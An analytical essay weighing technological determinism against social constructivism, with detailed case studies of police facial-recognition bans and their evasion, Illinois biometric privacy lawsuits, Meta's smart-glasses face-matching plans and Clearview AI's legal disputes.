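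Established manufacturers were rarely willing to abandon products they had already invested in, so Sperry often had to create a company as well as a device. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for this kind of inertia when it builds up in a large system. He developed the idea in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). Early on, fairly weak opponents could block electric power. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* describes how apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years.

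Later, the system becomes much harder to stop. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg explains that growing systems tend to absorb the parts of their surroundings that could disrupt them, as when a large company buys its suppliers. Systems sometimes grow for technical reasons too. A power company uses its plant more efficiently if it serves a wide area where customers need electricity at different times of day, so small local networks tend to join into large ones.

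Momentum can look like determinism to someone who encounters a system only once it is mature. But Hughes thought systems acquire momentum from earlier decisions, and they can also lose it, as The Society Pages points out. A city can therefore decline to buy a surveillance camera network much more easily than it can remove one after ten years, when detectives have built their routines around it. Evidence that cities can refuse these networks is thus only weak evidence that they can remove them.

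Acting early seems sensible but is difficult, for reasons David Collingridge explained in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the later difficulty to groups that have come to depend on the technology and want it to continue.

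Collingridge's dilemma can make control of a technology "costly and slow", but not impossible. A determinist could use the dilemma to argue that control always comes too early or too late, but Collingridge did not draw that conclusion. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect his remedies. He advised governments to favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep alternatives available and to manage how much society depends on any one system. Many small units usually leave more room to change course than a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

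Genus and Stirling also note that people may learn enough from similar earlier decisions to avoid the biggest mistakes. A legislator who has never seen a new kind of camera network in use can still know what happened with wiretaps. A moratorium is another possible response, since it keeps a system from gathering momentum while people study it. But it only helps if somebody does study it or another city's experience provides the evidence.

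### Winner's criticism and the replies

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought constructivists had explained too little. Brey summarises four complaints from Winner's 1991 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*:

- Constructivists study how technologies come about and neglect what they do to people afterwards.
- They study the groups that took part in the design and overlook those that others suppressed or shut out.
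- They miss deeper cultural and economic causes, as well as any dynamics that belong to the technology itself.
- They avoid moral and political judgement.

Brey thought Winner's criticisms were mostly fair when Winner made them. But he thought only the one about deeper causes challenged constructivism as a way of explaining technical change. The others were about its narrow scope, which constructivists had begun to widen by 1997, when Brey was writing.

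Eduardo Aibar replied on the question of excluded groups that researchers can study the knowledge, goals and values of people who failed to influence a design as well as those of people who succeeded. This is a good answer in principle, but researchers still have to find the people who failed, who may have left few traces in the records of the firm that built the device. Drivers whose license plates end up in a police database, for example, were probably not at the meetings where engineers decided how long to keep the data.

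Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour introduced the idea of a script, meaning the assumptions about users that designers build into a device. The Ordinary bicycle suited a rider in trousers much better than one in a long skirt. In his best-known example, Winner wrote that the low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches kept poor and black New Yorkers away. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story was not true. Designs can still exclude people, but researchers have to check whether a design did so rather than infer it from the design's shape.

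The complaint about deeper causes is harder to answer. Pinch and Bijker always meant to connect their groups to the wider society, but at first constructivists did little of this work. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, propose adding ideas from organisational sociology and political economy to help explain why some groups have more influence than others. Without such ideas, an account of a dispute between a police department and a residents' association could treat them only as two groups with different interpretations and overlook the department's budget and legal powers.

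Unintended effects are also a problem for the strong version, which holds that everything about a technology results from what groups made of it. Wiebe Bijker replied that after closure, people have invested so much in a device that its meaning becomes hard to change, and it can then seem to determine what society does. Brey accepts that this reply allows for some effects that no group fully controls. But with it, Bijker also comes close to Hughes's position and concedes much of what soft determinists believe about mature technologies.

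Bijker hoped that showing people how technology could have developed differently would encourage them to control it democratically. Brey found no convincing evidence that it had, and cited examples collected by Sheila Jasanoff in which powerful groups used constructivist studies for their own ends.

### Does evidence from distant societies count?

Bicycles and missiles are only two cases, and Dafoe's point about scale implies that a close study of either will tend to find choices. Constructivists would have a stronger argument if whole societies had followed different technological paths. Matthijs Maas has collected surprising pre-industrial cases of this kind and defends their relevance in *No True Scotland* (2026). The title refers to the trick of saving a generalisation by disqualifying the exceptions. If someone claims that all technological civilisations converge, and then says that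 any society that diverged was not a true technological civilisation, no evidence could count against the claim.

Maas considers five ways to decide which societies to include and finds none of them defensible. One is to look for familiar signs of civilisation, such as monuments, roads and armies. But if certain technologies are part of the definition, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations developed them. Neolithic farmers in Britain also built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in size and age to the pyramids of Giza, without an Egyptian-style state.

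Another approach is to look for great works that have lasted, but this favours societies that built in stone. In the second century the Kushans put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down. Maas also rejects choosing the societies that treated people best, because oppressive societies had important technologies too, and choosing the most resilient ones, because states sometimes fell to rivals with simpler tools.

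The last option is to count only societies that helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Maas takes this option most seriously, and it gives determinists their best answer. It fits Heilbroner's view that determinism holds only under certain institutions. He wrote that an "economic force field" makes the path of technology easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If he is right, the older cases may be real examples of divergence and still tell us little about modern economies.

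Maas replies that historians do not agree on what caused the Industrial Revolution. Which earlier technologies are relevant depends on whether one stresses coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement. This is a good objection to dismissing particular societies in advance, but it does not refute Heilbroner's claim that markets now select technologies more consistently than anything did before.

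Maas recommends including premodern societies by default and then weighing each case on its merits, while accepting that we can probably learn more from recent societies similar to our own. That seems right, but a collection of surprising divergences can only show that divergence is possible, not how common it was. Similarly, Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple inventions could not show how often people failed to invent things.

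Geography also explains some differences. Hughes cites Louis Hunter's finding that steamboats on the Mississippi differed in technical detail from those on eastern rivers and coasts, and takes it as evidence that no single design is best everywhere. But the boats differed because the waters did, so a determinist can accept the example. It is more useful to compare places with similar conditions and markets and access to the same products. Modern surveillance technology offers many such comparisons, and Heilbroner's force field should operate in all the places compared.

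### What each theory predicts

Constructivists can make their theory unfalsifiable too. If a banned technology comes back, they can say that police and vendors turned out to be the stronger groups, and if it doesn't, they can say that its opponents were stronger.

The same problem arises with AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people who barely resist. He expects opposition to form, some systems to become locked in, and AI to spread at different speeds under different political regimes. All three are plausible, but opposition would restrain AI while lock-in would entrench it, so it matters which is stronger.

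The table shows what each theory would predict when an effective surveillance technology that people want to use meets serious opposition. It contrasts fairly strong versions of both theories, and a real case may fit one on some rows and the other on the rest.

| Question | Determinism predicts | Constructivism predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How long does restraint last? | Briefly, until the tool improves or the pressure to use it grows | As long as its supporters stay organised and the law remains enforceable |
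| What happens to the function? | It returns by displacement, through another vendor, agency, place or tool | Some of it stays away, especially where the rules cover the substitutes |
| What happens to the design? | It comes back in much the same form | Sellers and users redesign it to satisfy opponents or courts |
| Do similar places end up alike? | Yes, holdouts converge on adoption | No, differences last even with the same products on sale |
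| What best explains the outcome? | Cost, performance and competition | Organisation, law and who has the power to enforce it |

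## Have bans on police facial recognition held?

Most of the American cities that banned police facial recognition between 2019 and 2021 appear to have kept their bans. A few places have repealed or loosened theirs, and officers elsewhere have evaded bans by asking neighbouring forces for help. Very few places have adopted new bans since 2021. The European Union prohibits most live facial recognition by police, while British forces scan millions of faces a year.

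### How a face search works and why it goes wrong

Nearly all known police use of facial recognition in the United States is retrospective, meaning an officer compares a face from, say, a shop's security camera with stored photographs. Live recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist, matters more in the European cases below.

The software turns each face into a list of numbers and ranks the stored photographs by how close their numbers are to those of the officer's picture, without establishing who the person is. An algorithm may return dozens of candidates, and a person then has to choose among them, according to a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, 2024). *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (Spivack and Garvie, 2023) describes a search for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine in Jacksonville, Florida. The search returned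 five candidates. Police arrested one of them, Willie Allen Lynch, and neither he nor his lawyer learned who the other four were.

False matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search of ten million photographs will then produce about ten false matches, whether or not the culprit's is among them. Those ten strangers will look like the culprit, so a detective or witness who checks the result by eye may well agree with it. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance on Facial*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), links at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups that went wrong in this way.

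In December 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that false positives in facial recognition were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). That range is for one-to-one matching, such as unlocking a phone, so it doesn't directly measure errors in police searches.

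Individual cases shaped the public argument more than these statistics did. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on a false match and held him for 30 hours. The New York Times reported his arrest that June, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, when many city councils were already rewriting police rules. By April 2026, Yu and Wessler could name 14 people, most of them Black, whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match.

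Basing a ban on the software's errors is risky, because software improves. In November 2023, the New York Police Department updated its policy to reflect what it called major improvements in accuracy (NYPD, *Facial Recognition*, 2026). Better software would not undermine an objection to surveillance itself, but that objection may be less persuasive to people who mainly worry about mistakes.

### The first bans and what they left out

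In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban the use of facial recognition by its police and other departments (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the ban did not cover federal use at airports and ports, or use by businesses and private individuals. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, soon followed with their own bans.

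Many more cities acted in 2020. Austin passed its ban in June, in the same resolution that restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. In September, Portland, Oregon, passed the broadest ban, which also covered restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. That measure prompted Amazon to lobby the city for the first time, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

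The movement stalled after 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023. In May 2024 MacMillan cited an industry association's count of 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont. Yu and Wessler put the number at "more than 20" in 2026. Counting Vermont is a little generous, since the state allows searches in certain serious cases.

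The bans also differ in what they forbid. The weakest stop a city from buying or running the software but let its police use somebody else's results. The digital rights group EFF warned that cities also had to prohibit information derived from face recognition, since employees could otherwise ask outsiders to run searches. The Markup examined 17 bans and found officials in six cities who said their rules left this loophole. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs that another government entity operates. Council member Ricky Burgess told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition," but voted for the ordinance under protest.

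Officials sometimes disagree about what their own law means. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought the force could accept matches from other agencies and from businesses. An ACLU lawyer replied that the ordinance barred the city from spending any resources on facial recognition, including an officer's time.

### Searches that neighbouring forces ran

Police in San Francisco and Austin have repeatedly evaded even stricter bans. San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches in 2020 and 2021, according to a summary the department gave the county's board of supervisors. None returned a match. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

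Austin's resolution prohibits the use of "information obtained" from facial recognition, unless the city manager approves an exception for imminent danger. Austin officers still received at least 13 sets of results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs from the web. In at least six cases, an Austin officer had explicitly asked for the search. Most went through one Leander officer, whose name Austin detectives had passed around as someone who could help.

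Police can also receive a match they didn't request. In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin with a suspect's photograph, and a regional intelligence centre ran it through face-matching software and sent back a name. The centre is a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, so the city's ban does not bind it. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the worst thing he could do was "hold onto a potential match". Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, believes officers commonly circulated such bulletins hoping to get matches back. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

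The documented totals are small. Austin's 13 cases ran from May 2022 to January 2024, or about eight a year. The New York Police Department, which has no ban, reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 alone. New York has roughly nine times as many people, but even per resident, Austin's known rate was less than one per cent of New York's. Secret searches could make Austin's true rate several times higher, but it would still be far below New York's. On present evidence, the bans prevented most, but not all, of the searches that the two forces would otherwise have run.

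### Repeals, an expiry and a turn towards conditions

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. Little more than a year later, its police chief was pressing the council to loosen the ban, which both the chief and the mayor said restricted officers too much. In July 2022, after a sharp rise in murders, the council voted to allow facial recognition searches in investigations of violent crime.

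The New Orleans police did not stay within the looser rule either. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been scanning faces live on the city's streets since early 2023 and sending alerts to officers' phones, although the law allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police superintendent had paused the alerts a month earlier. This is the strongest American example of displacement, because facial recognition came back through a private supplier in a more intrusive form than the city had banned.

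Virginia reversed itself even faster. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval, and in 2022 it replaced that rule. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* described the replacement as mainly subjective guidelines that allow broad use, but the new law also sets accuracy standards for the software and prohibits police from arresting someone on a match alone.

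California's three-year moratorium on face matching with police body cameras expired in January 2023. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had backed the moratorium, then proposed a bill to permit some police use, while the ACLU supported a rival bill to extend the body-camera ban until 2034. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) found that California had neither renewed nor replaced the moratorium two years after it expired. An end date can make a moratorium easier to pass, but opponents of the technology must then win a second vote to keep the restriction in place.

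Elsewhere, states have mostly added conditions without banning the technology. Laperruque counted 15 states with some limit on police use at the end of 2024, up from a dozen in 2022. Four required a warrant, a court order or probable cause, six confined searches to serious crimes, and seven prohibited arrests based solely on a match. Detectives can easily get a warrant when they have a photograph of someone committing a crime, since the picture supplies probable cause. Getting a warrant to identify everyone at a protest would be much harder.

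The rule against relying solely on a match still allows the match to be nearly all the evidence, and the match could influence a witness who then supplies the rest. Detroit accepted stricter terms in 2024 when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police must now find other evidence before they put a matched person in a photo line-up, and they cannot tell the witness about the match.

Public opposition can stop police from using facial recognition even without a new law. Milwaukee police wanted to give the company Biometrica 2.5 million booking photographs in return for its software. They had already relied on neighbouring forces' searches in 18 investigations (Morales and Gutierrez 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). At a five-hour public meeting on 5 February 2026, a police inspector revealed that the department was still using such searches.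 A state law had removed the oversight commission's power over police policy, so it couldn't order a halt. But the police chief, Jeffrey Norman, suspended all use of facial recognition the next day, and the county sheriff later dropped plans to work with Biometrica.

At that February meeting, according to Morales and Gutierrez, Norman had essentially said that the force would almost inevitably end up with the technology. He was partly predicting his own department's choices. He can lift his own directive, and the force has promised to abstain only until it finishes a formal policy, so Milwaukee's restraint is much easier to reverse than an ordinance.

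Maui residents asked the county to ban facial recognition before the police had started using it. In September 2026, a council committee postponed a bill that would have regulated police searches, and one member said she would prefer a simple prohibition, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill, delays facial recognition technology* (2026).

### What became of the companies' pledges

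In June 2020 three large technology companies also pledged to limit facial recognition. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using the face-matching feature of its Rekognition service for a year. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. The sponsors of a bill in Congress to halt government use of the technology cited these pledges in a press release (reproduced in IPVM, 2020).

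Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 and gave no end date. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition to review images and video, but Amazon said its restriction on face matching by police still applied. Congress has still not passed the law that Microsoft set as its condition. In 2024 Microsoft also prohibited American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

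IBM's pledge turned out to be the narrowest. In 2023 it took a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the system was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

These pledges did little to limit American police, because they could buy from specialist suppliers. Leander had Clearview, and Milwaukee was negotiating with Biometrica. Florida's statewide system, one of the longest-running in the country, uses algorithms from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The three companies' refusal kept their own products out of many searches but left the market open to others, much as Amodei expects would happen if one AI developer stopped.

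### The lawsuits of 2026 and the bill in Congress

In 2026, several people sued over false matches or won early rulings. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June over his arrest in 2024. Software had given a similarity score of 93 per cent between his photograph and one of a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles away. That score measures how alike two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same man. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) alleges that the police did not tell the court that a search of license plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby.

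In September Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint says she had never been to the state before police arrested her for bank thefts there. She was jailed for months, although part of that time also involved unrelated probation matters in Tennessee. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the facial recognition search.

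Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, and her case also began with a search outside the department that sought her arrest. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list replied with her name. A law that covered information from other people's searches might have kept both matches from reaching detectives, but one that only stopped a police department from owning the software would not have.

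On 6 November this year, a judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match to proceed. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits.

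Meredith has not decided whether the detective is liable, and other courts do not have to follow the ruling. The ruling would also leave police free to use a match as a lead. According to the complaint, Florence's policy already treated matches only as leads, so the added pressure comes from the possibility that an officer who ignores such a policy will have to pay. The ACLU's list in April did not include Osorio, which suggests that there have been more wrongful arrests than the known cases.

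City bans cannot restrain federal agencies, whose use of facial recognition is growing. Customs and Border Protection is extending face matching to all foreign travellers at air, land and sea entry points during 2026, Mills reports, and immigration officers also have a phone app that identifies people by their faces. In February four Democrats proposed banning such technology at the two main immigration agencies, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from Pramila Jayapal's office.

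On 25 September Democrats reintroduced the broader Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. According to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026), the bill would bar federal agencies from using systems that identify people by face, voice or gait until Congress passed another act to allow it. Courts could not admit evidence gathered in violation of the ban, and people whose data an agency used unlawfully could sue. Some federal grants would go only to states and cities that adopted similar moratoriums, which would give neighbouring forces a reason to stop running each other's searches.

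The bill's sponsors first introduced it in June 2020 and did so again in 2023. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first.

### Europe's prohibition and Britain's expansion

The European Union's AI Act treats live recognition more strictly than retrospective searches. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using live recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

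A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can rely on any of the exceptions, so the full prohibition stays in place if its government does nothing. The prohibition doesn't cover retrospective searches, which fall under lighter rules.

Governments have used that freedom differently. Before the Act applied, France permitted software that scanned crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics for dangers such as abandoned bags. Its law expressly excluded facial recognition, even though an event of that size gives police an unusually strong reason to want it. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics argued that this violated Article 5. Whether it did depends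 partly on how quickly police match the images, because searching recorded images some time later may not count as live recognition.

Britain, outside the EU, has no equivalent statute, and its most important restriction came from a court. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff where he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and protesting in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not properly checked the software for bias by race or sex.

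But the judges did not think live recognition was disproportionate in itself. Clearer policies and software testing were enough to answer every objection the court upheld, and police did both. The judgment changed how forces used the cameras, and may have made expansion easier by showing them what a lawful deployment would need.

British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to figures from the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. It counted ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces, a far better record than in early British trials, though most of the ten people misidentified were Black. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

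Police in Britain and the EU can buy similar products and face similar crimes, so cost and performance don't easily explain the contrast. This supports the constructivist prediction that places with the same tools can remain different. But Article 5 has applied for less than two years and has not yet been tested by the kind of crisis that makes governments want exceptions.

### Answers to the four case questions

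Police could use facial recognition and wanted it. Detectives in cities with bans risked breaking the law to get searches, which is good evidence of demand, though it doesn't show how much crime the searches solve.

Most of the restraint on police facial recognition came from political and legal decisions. City councils passed the American bans after local campaigns, a court imposed Britain's conditions, and EU legislators wrote Article 5. The companies' pauses mattered less because police still had other suppliers.

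The restraints have lasted for very different periods. Virginia's lasted about a year, New Orleans's about 19 months and California's three years. San Francisco's has lasted more than seven years, through a national rise in murders and a change of mayor. The surviving bans contradict the strict claim that no police force can do without its own facial recognition. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that most forces will adopt it, because only a small minority of places have bans and few others have passed them since 2021.

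Police in some cities with bans regained some use of facial recognition through outside organisations. Neighbouring forces ran a small number of known searches for police in San Francisco and Austin, and Project NOLA sent live alerts to police in New Orleans. The city bans never covered federal agencies, so a resident of a city with a ban can still have their face scanned at the city's airport or by an immigration officer on the street.

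## Have privacy lawsuits stopped companies from identifying faces?

Lawsuits have pushed some companies to drop or narrow products that identify faces, and the most effective suits have relied on one Illinois law. Facebook switched off its face tagging in 2021. Clearview AI, which police in Leander used to run face searches for Austin, gave up most of its private customers but still sells to police. Shops in most of the United States can still scan the faces of people who walk in, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, has been developing face recognition for smart glasses.

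### How the Illinois law works

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt and raised fears about who would get its records. The Act requires a private company to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get the person's written consent, before it records their fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry. The company can't sell the data even with consent. The Act exempts government agencies, contractors working for them and many financial firms, so it does not restrict police face searches.

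Many privacy laws leave enforcement to a regulator with limited staff. The Illinois Act lets the people affected sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself, in a case about a 14-year-old whose thumbprint the Six Flags amusement park had taken for a season pass. The ruling mattered because hardly anyone could prove that a stored faceprint had harmed them.

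A supermarket chain that scanned the faces of 10,000 Illinois shoppers without asking could owe $1,000 for each shopper, or $10 million in total, and $50 million if it acted recklessly. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. If each shopper came in 50 times a year, the chain could owe between $500 million and $2.5 billion for one year's 500,000 scans. White Castle, the burger chain sued in that case, estimated that it might owe its employees $17 billion for fingerprint scans.

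In 2024, the legislature amended the law so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. This lowers the supermarket's bill back to between $10 million and $50 million. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature counts as written consent. Damages still multiply by the number of people, however, so a company with millions of users could still owe very large sums.

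The Act restrains companies more when consent is harder to get. An app can show a consent form, but a shop can't collect a signature from everyone who comes in, so the Act nearly bans face recognition on cameras pointed at strangers. Some companies have kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognises faces, and Amazon does not offer face recognition on its Ring doorbells in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. People in neighbouring Indiana can buy both. Cost and performance are the same in the two states, so the law is the most likely explanation for the difference.

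### Facebook's face tagging

In 2010, Facebook began suggesting names for the people in users' photographs. Its software scanned each uploaded picture for the user's friends. The technology came from Face.com, an Israeli firm that Facebook later bought, according to Privacy SOS. Carlo Licata, an Illinois man, argued in an early suit that the practice broke the state's law.

In July 2020 Facebook offered $650 million to settle the litigation, as Fortune (2020) reported, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2021. The suit covered roughly seven million people. At the Act's minimum of $1,000 each, Facebook could have owed about $7 billion, more than ten times what it agreed to pay. The settlement was less than one per cent of its 2020 revenue, small enough that the company could have treated it as a cost of doing business.

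But in November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system everywhere. More than a third of its daily users had turned it on. Digital Trends reports that the company deleted more than a billion faceprints, the numerical templates that let software recognise a person, after growing criticism from privacy advocates and regulators.

The Illinois lawsuit probably contributed to the worldwide shutdown, since the settlement gave managers a figure for what a mistake over consent might cost. But it can't fully explain the decision. Facebook had been moving users since 2019 to a setting that was off by default, and it could have kept offering the feature to people who agreed. The company was also in the middle of a wider scandal over documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen. Tagging was a convenience that brought in little money directly, so it was fairly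 cheap to give up.

Facebook was still liable for having made the faceprints after it deleted them. Texas sued three months after the announcement, under a law that only its attorney general can enforce, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion. The shutdown was also easier to reverse than the number of deleted faceprints suggests, because Facebook kept the photographs and DeepFace, the software that had produced the faceprints.

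### Meta's smart glasses

Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024, when it began testing face matching to catch scam advertisements that use pictures of celebrities and to let people recover locked accounts. At first it left out Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union, where it did not have regulatory clearance. It later introduced the tools in Britain and the EU.

Glasses are a bigger step because they would identify passers-by. According to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, which draws on documents seen by the New York Times, Meta had been discussing since early 2025 how to release a feature called Name Tag. It planned to offer it first to people attending a conference for the blind, but did not do so that year. An internal memo proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack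 the company would be busy with other things.

The memo is unusually direct evidence about restraint. Meta's staff evidently thought the technology was nearly ready and that public opposition was a main obstacle. They were planning the timing around that opposition, which they expected to weaken.

Opposition did not weaken much. When the plan became public in February 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, and state enforcers to keep the face recognition feature off the market. Three senators demanded details in March, according to Senator Markey's office (2026), though they accepted that the technology might help blind people.

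In June the magazine WIRED found the feature's code in the glasses' app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) explains that one AI model detected faces, a second cropped them, and a third turned them into biometric data to compare with faceprints stored on the phone. The glasses would then alert the wearer to a match. Meta had not switched the feature on. It said it was only exploring the idea, had made no final decision and was not building a central database of faces.

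Meta removed facial recognition code from its smart glasses app a day after WIRED's report and denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The removal is a small concession, since an update can put the code back.

Two families, one from Illinois and one from California, sued in September. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) says they accuse Meta of using photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test the system, including pictures of people who had no account. They want damages and an order for Meta to stop. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* adds that they are seeking the $1,000 or $5,000 per violation that Illinois law allows, and that Meta calls the suit meritless. When Sumsub reported the filing, the court had not decided whether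 the families could sue on behalf of everyone affected.

This suit tries to restrain development as well as deployment, which is harder under a state law. In 2020, two Illinois residents objected to being included in a collection of a million annotated face images that IBM had made to study fairness in face recognition. They also sued other companies over the collection, as Boing Boing (2020) noted. Microsoft and Amazon won their cases two years later because whatever they had done with the images had happened mostly outside Illinois. Meta could try the same defence.

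At the end of October, Senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey wrote to Meta again about the glasses, calling them "tailor-made" for invading privacy, and gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). As of late 2026, Meta sells glasses with cameras and has written much of the software they would need to recognise people, but it has neither released the feature to consumers nor abandoned it.

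### Clearview AI

Clearview copied photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* puts the number of faces at 60 billion. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to their sources. Until 2020, Clearview let shops and other businesses, as well as police, try the service.

The ACLU sued that year under the Illinois Act. In the settlement, signed in May 2022, Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals access to its database, anywhere in the United States. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois until May 2027, including the state's police, whom the Act itself does not restrict. Clearview had already promised in 2020 to drop its private customers, and the settlement made that promise enforceable in court.

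A separate group of lawsuits ended in a settlement that gave the people in Clearview's database a 23 per cent stake in the company, because Clearview could not afford to pay them all damages. The stake was worth about $52 million when a federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025, and the people who objected to Clearview's business will receive more if it does well.

European regulators relied on fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no offices in the EU and says the regulators have no power over it. There is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines. Vlačihová regards Clearview as a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and thinks it is going badly.

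In Britain, one such dispute has lasted more than three years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned both in 2023, on the grounds that Clearview served only foreign police and government agencies. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal restored the regulator's jurisdiction. Clearview got permission to appeal again in December 2025.

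In October 2026, Clearview was still arguing that its service does not monitor anyone's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also said that an order to delete data could end its business, presumably because it can't easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain. If so, a deletion order threatens it far more than a fine does, but a British court would still need a way to make an American company obey.

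Clearview still sells to government agencies. US immigration enforcement is a paying customer, as Cushing and Masnick describe. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Many of Clearview's critics might accept its use to find missing people.

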